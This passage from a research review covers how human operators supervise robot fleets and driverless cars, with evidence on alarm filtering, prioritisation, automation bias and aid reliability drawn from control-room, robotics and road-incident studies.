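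Two expert operators, who had each completed about 100 runs, supervised three or four robots on an outdoor course with 16 hidden objects. In half of the missions they could redirect or steer the robots at any time, and in the other half the robots explored on their own. The operators had to check the robots' finds in both conditions.

| | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
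| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Area covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Most of the difference in finds came from one pair of missions. An obstacle had left only a narrow gap, and the robots exploring alone got stuck and found seven objects. With the operator's help, the robots got past the obstacle and found 14. In the other missions the scores were close, and the total of 81 apparently includes two objects submitted after time had run out. The operators therefore helped mainly by rescuing robots from a situation the robots couldn't handle alone.

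Intervening also took attention away from checking finds. Operators took longer to review and submit finds when they could intervene, and rated the work as more demanding. Order may explain part of this, because each operator did the mission with intervention first and had already seen many of the objects when they repeated the course with the robots exploring alone.

The number of finds an operator must check also depends on the robots. The object detectors had to be sensitive enough to work in unfamiliar places, so they raised many false alarms. For the DARPA final, the team added software on the robots that tracked detections by location, which led to far fewer reports without making the detectors less sensitive.

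After watching the robots carry out missions autonomously, one operator decided to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to intervene. Robinson and colleagues also quote an operator who described an earlier cave run in which people took over from robots they did not trust, rolled them over and damaged them.

Bolarinwa and colleagues studied the same question by simulating an operator and teams of four to ten robots dismantling a nuclear site. Jobs finished sooner when the operator collaborated with the robots and later when the operator intervened, whatever the size of the team. This agrees with the advice to intervene sparingly, but the result depends on how the researchers programmed the operator. Intervening may also be worth the delay if the job would otherwise fail.

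### Driverless cars that ask for help

Driverless taxis take supervision by exception further than most robot fleets. Nobody watches a particular car. When a car's software has low confidence in what to do, it sends a question to a remote operator, who may see that car for a few seconds and never again. The software therefore determines both when an operator looks at the car and what question the operator answers.

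Seven companies, including the truck developer Aurora (2026), described how their operators assist autonomous vehicles in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo runs the largest of these services in the United States. When one of its cars requests help, software assigns the request to someone in a shared pool of operators who has passed the test for that type of question. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and according to Waymo's letter, it resolves most of its questions before anyone answers.

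An operator in such a system can help only with problems that the car recognises, and the car may follow the operator's answer even when it is wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

The questions also change as the cars improve. In 2022, about 90 per cent of remote interactions at Motional, another developer, were about unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent, because the cars had learned to get around most of them. Fewer questions mean a higher fan-out, but if the remaining ones are harder, each may take longer to answer. A company that plans its staffing from old interaction times could then have too few operators.

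No company has published the figures needed to calculate its fan-out. Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to say how often operators intervene. The best available figures are from Waymo (2026), which had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 cars per operator. The real ratio, which Waymo keeps confidential, probably differs because not every car is on the road at once and some of the 70 operators specialise in collisions and other emergencies. If each request took 30 seconds, including any waiting, a fan-out of 43 would require the average car to drive for 21 minutes between requests.

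### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an operator to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

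Waymo's January filing to California's regulator gives the fullest account of what happened (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual level, and operators took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections until an answer came, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

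Over those eleven hours the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and Waymo notes that heavy traffic or other drivers caused some of them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well.

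The delays still had serious effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline was a second queue for human attention, and it was overloaded at the same time as the first.

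Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That fairly describes the staffing and the slow response, but the cars' design also contributed, because they requested confirmation for something they could usually do alone and then waited for an answer. Aurora says it requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway, but a car in the middle of a crowded intersection has fewer safe options.

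### Why averages fail when many cars ask at once

An operator can look after many cars because the cars usually need help at different times. The power cut gave hundreds of them a reason to request help at once. Waymo has not published its request rates, but an invented example shows how much the timing matters.

Suppose a city has 800 driverless cars and 30 remote operators. Each car normally drives for 21 minutes between requests, and an operator takes 30 seconds to answer each one. On average, 19 operators are busy. If the requests are independent, this number typically varies by about its square root, roughly four, so 30 operators are almost always enough.

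Then the power fails, and each car reaches a dark signal after three minutes of driving and waits for an operator's answer. Answering every car without delay would now take about 114 operators. The 30 on duty can give only 60 answers a minute, so each car gets one about every 13 minutes and spends almost ten of them waiting. Cars block intersections all over the city, even though the operators work as fast as before and the average for the year hardly changes.

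A larger fleet normally needs proportionally fewer spare operators. If cars request help independently, four times as many cars produce only about twice the random variation in the number of requests. This advantage disappears when a shared cause makes many cars request help at once, because a fleet four times as large then sends four times as many extra requests.

One stalled machine can also delay others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so it might have been necessary to free particular cars first. The best car to help may be one with an easy question and ten others stuck behind it. A queue that treats each car separately cannot account for this, and neither would the bandit method, because it calculates the value of helping each machine separately.

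### One answer for the whole fleet

Hiring enough operators for the busiest hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so it is usually better to stop the machines from sending the same request hundreds of times. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, and its product director told San Francisco's supervisors at a hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, as ABC7 News reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told the same hearing that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems.

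Sending one message about a whole district works much like redundant alarm processing in a control room, where one alarm for the cause replaces many for its effects. It carries a similar risk, since a wrong message affects every car in the district, rather than the one intersection affected by a wrong answer to a single car. If someone marks too large an area, or power returns to only some of the signals, the cars still have to judge each intersection correctly.

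Another option is to reduce the number of machines when operators are busy. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. This helps most before the queue forms. A company can't immediately withdraw cars that are carrying passengers, and San Francisco received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

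The four robots in the nuclear building could all lose contact within seconds if they share a radio relay and it breaks down. A display that ranks robots separately would show four urgent problems, and the operator might try to reconnect each robot in turn. Software that compared the times and locations of the four alerts could list the relay first, with the affected robots underneath. The robots would also need to behave safely while they waited, for example by stopping clear of doorways so that none blocked another's way out.

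## Do operators perform better when information is selected for them?

Tests on trained operators have often found small benefits, and sometimes none, from the kind of selection that lists one broken relay in place of four lost robots. The most thorough test compared prioritisation with suppression in a simulated nuclear control room.

### The Halden experiment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews control-room designs, lacked good evidence on how alarm displays affect operators. Earlier studies had often changed several features at once, so nobody could tell which one caused the results. The NRC's report *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes an experiment that varied the features separately, using a full control-room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

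Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland worked in crews of two on a simulator that imitated their own plant. In each crew, one operator was responsible for the reactor and the other for the turbine. The operators had about ten years of control-room experience on average. After several days of training, each crew dealt with 16 disturbances, such as a turbine running too fast or a small leak of reactor coolant. Each run lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Plant experts had rated half of the disturbances as simple and half as complex.

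In some runs the crews received every alarm. In others, software removed nuisance alarms from the main display, leaving about half of all alarms, or removed both nuisance and redundant alarms, leaving about a quarter. The removed alarms either appeared silently in lists on separate screens (prioritisation) or stayed hidden until operators called them up (suppression).

The researchers also tried three types of display. One showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions across eight screens. A mixed display showed the most important alarms as tiles and listed the rest as messages. The third showed important alarms within diagrams of the plant and also had message lists. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight, and each crew used each of them in one simple and one complex disturbance. The comparison between suppression and prioritisation used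 only the mixed display.

To measure plant performance, the researchers compared five readings per disturbance, such as reactor pressure, with the values that ideal handling would produce. An expert watched each run and used a checklist prepared in advance to mark the detections and actions the crew completed. The researchers also paused the simulation to ask SAGAT-style questions about the plant and collect NASA-TLX workload ratings.

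### Fewer alarms, similar performance

Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. The table gives average scores with the mixed display across simple and complex disturbances. A lower plant deviation is better.

| Alarms on the main display | Plant deviation | Crew actions, out of 100 | Awareness, early / late | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 78 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 41 |
| About half, rest on separate screens | 0.82 | 66 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 39 |
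| About half, rest suppressed | 0.93 | 70 | 0.73 / 0.54 | 37 |
| About a quarter, rest on separate screens | 0.83 | 73 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 37 |
| About a quarter, rest suppressed | 1.09 | 80 | 0.69 / 0.59 | 41 |

No feature of the alarm system had a significant effect on the plant. The number of alarms did affect the crews' actions, but showing fewer alarms did not consistently improve them. Crews averaged 78 when the main display showed all the alarms, 68 when it showed half, and 76 when it showed a quarter. The NRC report calls this result puzzling and offers no firm explanation. With the tile display, halving the number of alarms made no significant difference to the crews' actions.

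Crews scored 75 on average with suppression and 70 with prioritisation, which was not a significant difference either. Workload also differed little. When the software removed half of the alarms, operators reported slightly less workload with suppression than with prioritisation. When it removed three-quarters, they reported slightly more with suppression, perhaps because they had to retrieve more of what they needed.

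With suppression, the average awareness score fell from 0.71 early in a run to 0.57 late in it. With prioritisation, it rose from 0.62 to 0.70. The researchers could not explain this, but the operators' comments suggest a possible reason. Early in a disturbance, operators mainly wanted to see which part of the plant was in trouble, and a short list makes that easier. Later they wanted to know the order in which alarms had arrived and to check that equipment had responded as expected, and some of the suppressed alarms would have helped with this. The drop in awareness did not show up in the other measures, so it may have concerned details that the crews did not need.

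Despite these results, ten of the twelve operators liked the greatest reduction best, and all twelve ranked the full set of alarms last. Ten also preferred suppression to prioritisation. They said the list of unimportant alarms contained little of use, could distract them, and might be mistaken for the main list. They did not want the software to delete alarms completely, and one operator said he preferred the greatest reduction on the assumption that the software's logic was 100 per cent correct.

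Operators can therefore like a display without performing better or feeling that their workload is lower. Several said they noticed the effect of having less information mainly after a disturbance was over, which may be why their preferences were so much clearer than their scores.

### How much can six crews show?

The experiment had 96 runs but only six crews, and results varied widely from run to run. On the score for crew actions, runs in the same configuration had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Each method of handling removed alarms had 24 runs, so the difference between their averages is uncertain by about five points, as much as the difference itself. By the same rough calculation, suppression would have had to raise or lower the score by about 15 points for the experiment to detect the effect reliably, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

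The experiment could also have produced false positives. The researchers ran many tests and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten, instead of the usual one in twenty. The awareness result passed a stricter threshold of one in a hundred, but it still needs repeating with more crews.

O'Hara and colleagues argue that the small effects were not a fault of the experiment. All the displays were well designed, and the operators had many other sources of information, including trend graphs and diagrams of the plant. Skilled people who can get the same information from several sources can compensate for a weakness in one of them. When messages arrived too fast to read, for example, many operators stopped using the list and looked at the tiles. One stopped using the alarm system altogether once he had recognised the disturbance.

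This explanation is plausible, and it limits how far the result applies. An operator whose robots are behind a shielding wall may have only one way to get a gamma reading, so removing that reading from the display could matter more than removing an alarm did at Halden. The researchers also avoided deliberately poor designs, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that hides something important.

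### Finding the unusual alarm

Earlier trials with control-room operators, reviewed in the NRC report, gave conflicting results on whether selection helps. In a 1985 experiment, also from Halden, seven two-person crews worked through 12 simulated scenarios. They detected 81 per cent of events that occurred early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of those that occurred late. Filtering out about half of the alarms had little effect on performance, although it should have made late events easier to see.

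A Japanese system, tested in the late 1980s with nine crews of three, had more success. It left the alarms visible and coloured them by importance: red for faults that needed action, yellow for cautions and green for status messages. The crews recognised the first fault no faster than with an ordinary alarm system. But they found a second fault significantly sooner in three of four scenarios, apparently because the colours kept them from fixating on the first.

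In a 1992 trial with 15 licensed operators, software suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown. Operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a conventional tile display. The trial changed the type of display as well as the number of alarms, so suppression may not account for all of the improvement. One operator objected that the timing of some normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

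Both positive results concern finding something unexpected among alarms that the operator already expects. Selection plausibly helps here, because software can recognise the expected alarms and move them out of the way. It helps less with noticing the first fault, when there are few other alarms to distract the operator. The failure of the 1985 system shows that selection does not always help operators find the unexpected. The systems used different rules and the crews faced different faults, so the trials cannot show which design is better.

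Shortening a list may also help simply by giving operators more time for each item. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* describes a study in which people had to pick out target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total, with information arriving every one, four or eight seconds. The speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the percentage did not. If the same is true in a control room, extra time is the main benefit of removing irrelevant alarms, and software that removed half of the alarms during a quiet hour would achieve very little.

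### When does the order of a list matter?

Sorting alarms by priority is a milder form of selection, because it removes none of them. The pipeline experiments at Louisiana State University compared lists sorted by priority with lists sorted by arrival time, and the results depended on the number and urgency of the alarms.

| Trial | Participants | Alarms per ten minutes, both lists | Effect of sorting by priority |
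|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 39 volunteers | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | Better at 20 only |
| 2011 | 25 professional operators | 20, 25 | No significant difference |
| 2014 | 31 participants | 10, 20 | Better, especially with a revised layout |

In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), each participant completed five short runs with each kind of list. The 2015 journal article on the experiment recommends sorting alarms by priority and limiting them to one a minute.

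The benefit at 20 alarms per ten minutes did not carry over to professionals in one-hour runs. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) found that their average times were slightly better with the sorted list, but not significantly. This may be because the professionals were experienced or because they received few high-priority alarms. The volunteers' results fit the second explanation, since sorting helped them when they had about seven high-priority alarms in ten minutes but not when they had about three.

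Sorting by priority therefore seems to help when several urgent alarms need attention at once, though the number at which it starts to help is uncertain. Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, reports that the details of the layout also matter. Participants were fastest and most accurate with a revised version of the priority list. However, each person used only one of the three layouts, with only about ten people per layout, so differences between people could account for some of the effect.

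A priority list can also obscure the order of arrival, a drawback that response times do not measure. The operators at Halden used that order to work out what had started a disturbance, and they disliked having too many separate lists because these hid the overall sequence.

### Letting operators choose what to see

Operators can also select information for themselves. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial with 45 working console operators at Sasol, a South African fuel and chemicals company. They faced six simulated alarm floods, each lasting eight to ten minutes and averaging 110 alarms per ten minutes. This is more than three times the highest rate in the pipeline experiments, but many of the alarms were repeats, with only about 30 different alarms in each flood.

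The operators used an ordinary alarm list or one of two displays that added an overview of the plant. One overview grouped recent alarms by equipment area, and the other also placed them along a timeline. On all three displays, operators could select one equipment area to see only its alarms. They then had to say which equipment had failed, which alarms showed this, and what was wrong.

Operators who selected one area at a time identified more of the problems. This strategy worked with all three displays and helped most with the timeline. It hides unrelated alarms that would obscure a pattern, and those alarms return as soon as the operator changes the selection. The evidence is a correlation, so the operators who used the strategy may have been better at the job anyway.

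Many operators did not use it, even though the researchers had taught it to them in a two-hour training session. They went back to reading a single long list, as they had before, which made the three displays almost equivalent. Some thought they were doing better this way because they were unaware of the alarms they had missed. Self-ratings can therefore favour the worse method, and a designer who relied on them could reject a useful display. Sasol later installed the timeline display in a control room for three months. All the operators in one of the two console areas chose to use it, as did half of those in the other area.

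### What robot studies add

Control rooms have the best experiments on removing or reordering information. Robot studies are usually smaller and often change several things at once.

One study supports showing operators more information. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) tested 16 students in pairs on a simulated emergency at Zwentendorf, a nuclear power plant in Austria. One student drove a ground robot with an arm and the other flew a drone with a radiation sensor. Each pair had to find a radiation source, turn the valve that made it safe, and bring a rescue dummy back to the start. The drone had to stay near the ground robot because its radio had a short range.

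Every pair did the mission three times, with a different setup each time and the setups in random order. In two of the runs, both students saw a shared display of the views from both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras in the building. They sat together for one of these runs and apart for the other. In the remaining run they sat together, but each student saw only the view from their own robot's camera and had to ask their partner about the rest.

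| Display and seating | Average time to complete the mission |
|---|---|
| Shared display, together | 293 seconds |
| Shared display, apart | 352 seconds |
| Own robot's camera only, together | 385 seconds |

Pairs who sat together took almost a third longer when each student saw only one camera feed. With the shared display, they also had the fewest collisions and the highest awareness score, at 91 per cent. The extra views evidently helped because the ground robot had a narrow view and its driver depended on the drone for guidance. Limiting each display to the student's own robot reduced clutter but left out half of the joint task.

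The shared display also added the three fixed cameras, so the result doesn't show how much students gained from seeing their partner's view. Each student also controlled only one robot, and five video feeds might be far less welcome to someone supervising four robots. The average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 38 when pairs sat together to 58 when they sat apart, but the display was the same in both cases, so the increase came from separating the students rather than from changing how much they were shown.

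Two studies described earlier also give reason for caution. Ruan and colleagues' scores reduced the workload people reported but did not help them find significantly more victims. With the interface in *FleetScape*, pilots still became less aware of individual drones as the fleet grew.

### Workload, awareness and results

Workload, awareness and results, such as the number of victims found or the time taken, do not have to improve together.

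A display can lower workload by giving the operator less to think about, which helps only if the operator did not need the missing information. It can raise awareness of things that don't affect the next decision. It can also improve performance without changing how hard the work feels, because operators may use the capacity they gain to take on more. The Halden operators strongly preferred fewer alarms, but their workload, awareness and performance showed almost no change, so preference is better treated as a separate outcome.

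Selecting information is most likely to help when several urgent items arrive together, or when an unusual item would otherwise be lost among expected ones. Sorting, colour and similar methods can also solve both problems while keeping everything on the screen. The Halden results give no good reason to expect selection to improve performance when a trained crew already has a well-organised display and other ways to check the plant. It is still unclear whether suppression works better than prioritisation, because operators preferred suppression but had better awareness late in a disturbance with prioritisation.

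Professional operators took part at Halden, at Sasol and in the second pipeline experiment, and the Halden simulator reproduced the pace of a real plant. But none of these trials tested a rare event during a long quiet shift. The participants knew that something would soon go wrong, and the Halden crews faced a disturbance in every run. In the nuclear building, an operator might watch four robots for weeks before one of them drives into serious contamination. A fair test of the display would include several uneventful hours and measure whether the operator noticed the contamination and stopped the robot in time.

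## What happens when the selection leaves out something that matters?

After weeks of quiet shifts, an operator may miss contamination because they have stopped looking or because the software never showed them the reading. The two failures are connected, because people look less closely when they have learned to trust the software.

### Misses and false alarms

Software that decides when to alert an operator can fail to report a real hazard (a miss) or raise a false alarm. With a given sensor, a designer can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

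Suppose gamma readings average 0.4 microsieverts per hour in clean places and 0.7 in lightly contaminated ones, and vary around both averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robots check 1,000 places, ten of them contaminated. On average, three possible alert thresholds would give these results:

| Alert above | Contaminated places missed, out of 10 | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Silences that are correct |
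|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 157 | 6% | 99.97% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 23 | 27% | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 79% | 99.5% |

At the highest threshold, the software misses half of the contaminated places. When it reports nothing, it is still right 99.5 per cent of the time because nearly every place is clean, so an operator who judged it by experience would find it very trustworthy.

Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) gives a rule for when an operator should check an alarm against the raw data, based on the effort of checking and the consequences of being wrong. The same reasoning applies when there is no alarm. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a hidden hazard, multiplied by the benefit of finding it, exceeds the effort of the check. If finding contamination is worth 1,000 times the effort of a check, the operator should check every silence at the highest threshold (0.5 per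 cent of 1,000 is 5) but none at the lowest (0.03 per cent of 1,000 is 0.3). At the lowest threshold, the operator can safely trust silence but has to find about ten real alerts among 157 false ones.

### How errors change an operator's habits

Researchers say an operator shows "compliance" by responding to an alert and "reliance" by not checking the raw data when there is no alert. In theory, false alarms weaken compliance and misses weaken reliance.

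In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid missed 32 of the 40 faults, and a fourth group's aid caught all 40 but also gave 32 false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

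| Aid | Average time to report a fault | Average time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | No alarms |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students whose aid missed faults still responded quickly to its alarms. They also watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95 per cent of the faults the aid missed, but their tracking suffered. False alarms made students slow to respond to true ones. They also harmed tracking while the aid was silent, even though its silence always meant that there was no fault. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they may damage trust in the aid as a whole.

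False alarms did more harm overall, but this is a poor reason to prefer misses in a robot display. The students knew that their aid missed most faults, they could check the gauge, and they learned after each trial whether they had been right. An operator who never finds out about a missed hazard has no reason to start looking more closely.

Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies found that people checked an aid less as it became more accurate. They went from mostly checking its silences to mostly accepting them when about 60 per cent were correct, and did the same with its alarms at about 70 per cent. These figures are approximate, because only three studies measured how often people checked alarms and only two measured how often they checked silences. But when hazards are rare, silence is correct far more than 60 per cent of the time, so operators would probably accept it at all three gamma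 thresholds, including the one that misses half of the contamination.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating the scores to the share of judgements the aid got right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77).

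Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies without a suitable comparison, added newer ones and measured the size of each effect. They estimated the threshold at 65 per cent, but the interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and without those two there would be no threshold to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

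The figure also depends on how an engineer counts cases where the software correctly gives no alert. In the gamma example, software that never raised an alert would be right 99 per cent of the time. Rein and colleagues found the same problem in software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. It passed the 65 per cent mark if they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none of them.

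More importantly, both analyses included only experiments in which people could see all the raw data, so the threshold applies to highlighting and alerts but may not hold for software that hides data.

People may also keep following an aid that they would do better to ignore, so designers can't count on operators to abandon a bad one. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, this overreliance can happen once an aid's reliability falls below about 75 per cent.

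### What people miss when a display highlights something else

Highlighting can make people overlook things even though it leaves every item on the screen. In experiments by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, people searched a simulated landscape for military targets while the display pointed to some of them. These cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected targets that had no cue, even when these were more important, such as a nuclear device. Less reliable cues helped less, but they also narrowed attention less.

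In a later search experiment using augmented reality, one group's cues were wrong in 17 per cent of trials. Cues that showed a target's location worked better overall than a picture of the target. However, when the most effective cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow it without examining the scene.

Something similar can happen to radiologists. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that people reading mammograms were less able to detect cancers that detection software had left unmarked. They could see the whole image, but the lack of a mark probably made them search less thoroughly or doubt what they saw.

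These are examples of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect evidence that contradicts it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) use the term only for following incorrect advice, and call a failure to cope with missing advice complacency. In a flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false alert telling them to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would not do this in response to such an alert.

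Incorrect advice gives the operator something to check, but an omission, whether on the display or in a language model's summary, does not. If the third robot's display highlights a healthy motor, the operator can look at the motor current and see that it is normal.

### Is it safer to automate information than decisions?

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used the four stages described earlier: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or also took over a later stage.

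Onnasch and colleagues measured correlations with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51), but also with worse performance after the automation failed (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). Workload tended to fall (−0.24), though this correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm was most likely to appear when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

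On this evidence, automating information is safer than automating decisions, perhaps because operators who still have to choose an action pay more attention to the situation. But in these experiments, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. A display that omits a gamma reading appears to work normally, and leaving the decision to the operator offers little protection if they lack the data needed to take over or choose correctly.

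It is also unclear how well the results apply to trained operators. Johnson (2025) describes the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures as clear. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that it is clear in complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments included people other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two.

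Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators used a full control-room simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures improved their situation awareness, the opposite of the average result in the meta-analysis, and did not change their performance or workload. One experiment cannot overturn a meta-analysis, but this one is closer to supervising robots in a nuclear building than most of the 18 in the meta-analysis are.

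### Can a rule know what is relevant?

In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (2002), David Woods, Emily Patterson and Emilie Roth raised the more basic objection that no rule fixed in advance can reliably pick out what matters. The importance of a piece of data depends on its context, including the other data and the observer's goals and expectations.

A battery at 40 per cent is unimportant when a robot is beside the exit but urgent when it is at the far end of the building. A normal reading can also be the most important one on the screen. If a robot drives up to a known radiation source and its gamma reading does not rise, the detector may have failed or someone may have moved the source. Software that hides normal readings would hide the only sign of either problem.

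One solution is to give the software a model of the context, as in Vista and nuisance alarm processing. A robot display could compare the battery level with the energy needed to return. It could also predict the gamma reading near a known source and raise an alert if the actual reading differed. These changes would solve the problems in the first and second examples, respectively.

Both solutions depend on someone having thought of the situation beforehand. The software also needs the relevant facts, some of which the operator may have learned elsewhere. If a colleague phones the operator to say that a pipe leaked in room four last night, a slightly damp floor in that room becomes important, but the software has no record of the call. Context models therefore reduce mistakes but do not fully answer the objection.

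Another approach, which Woods and colleagues favoured, is to organise the data so that people can see how items relate and judge for themselves what matters. A map with gamma readings plotted along each robot's path would show that one robot's readings had stayed flat near a known source. But operators need time and a reason to study such a display, and they may return to old habits, as many did at Sasol.

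### Telling the operator how sure the software is

Software can also show when it is uncertain, so that the operator knows when to check its output. Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, tested this with 60 students who controlled a simulated water system while diagnosing two kinds of nuclear fault. Some alarm systems showed only "OK" or "Alarm", and half of their alarms were false. Others added a "Warning", which was correct 10 per cent of the time, while their "Alarm" was correct 90 per cent of the time. "OK" was always correct in both types of system.

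The researchers scored how well students distinguished real faults from false alarms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When deciding which alerts to follow up for the first fault, students scored 0.92 with three states and 0.47 with two. This gap was almost inevitable, because nothing in the two-state system distinguished true alarms from false ones.

The diagnosis scores are better evidence. For the first fault, students scored 0.97 with three states and 0.92 with two. For the second, they scored 0.76 with three and 0.66 with two, because its indicators were sometimes misleading, which made it harder to diagnose. However, students tended not to respond to warnings, even though one in ten was real and a real warning in the nuclear building could mean a leak.

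People may also make poor use of an aid's stated certainty. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly accurate aid gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. People combined the aid's judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine their judgements.

Operators may understand uncertainty better when it is expressed as counts rather than probabilities. Schuler cites an experiment by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer in which 48 doctors estimated how likely it was that a patient with a positive test was ill. They were right in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 per cent when given counts of people. A robot display could show the operator that five of the last 20 similar alerts were real. In Schuler's own experiment, though, people who received information about the aid's accuracy adjusted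 only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience.

Any such warning also depends on the software registering its own uncertainty. A detector can give a wrong result with high confidence, especially for something unlike its training data, and the operator then sees the mistake displayed as highly certain.

### When the robot misses the hazard too

A robot often uses the same perception software to steer and to determine when to alert its operator. If the software misclassifies a hole in the floor as a shadow, the robot drives towards the hole. The operator needs to intervene but gets no alert, because the software has marked the floor as safe.

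If the steering and the alerts depend on the same detector, and it misses one hazard in 20, both fail for that hazard. With two detectors that each had this miss rate and made unrelated mistakes, both would fail for only one hazard in 400. Two detectors that use the same camera or similar training data would fall between these rates, because the same darkness or unfamiliar object could mislead both.

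An operator who watches the robot's video can notice things the robot fails to detect. But an operator who manages by exception has little reason to watch, and one with four robots cannot watch them all.

### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the data the car had recorded. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

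| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
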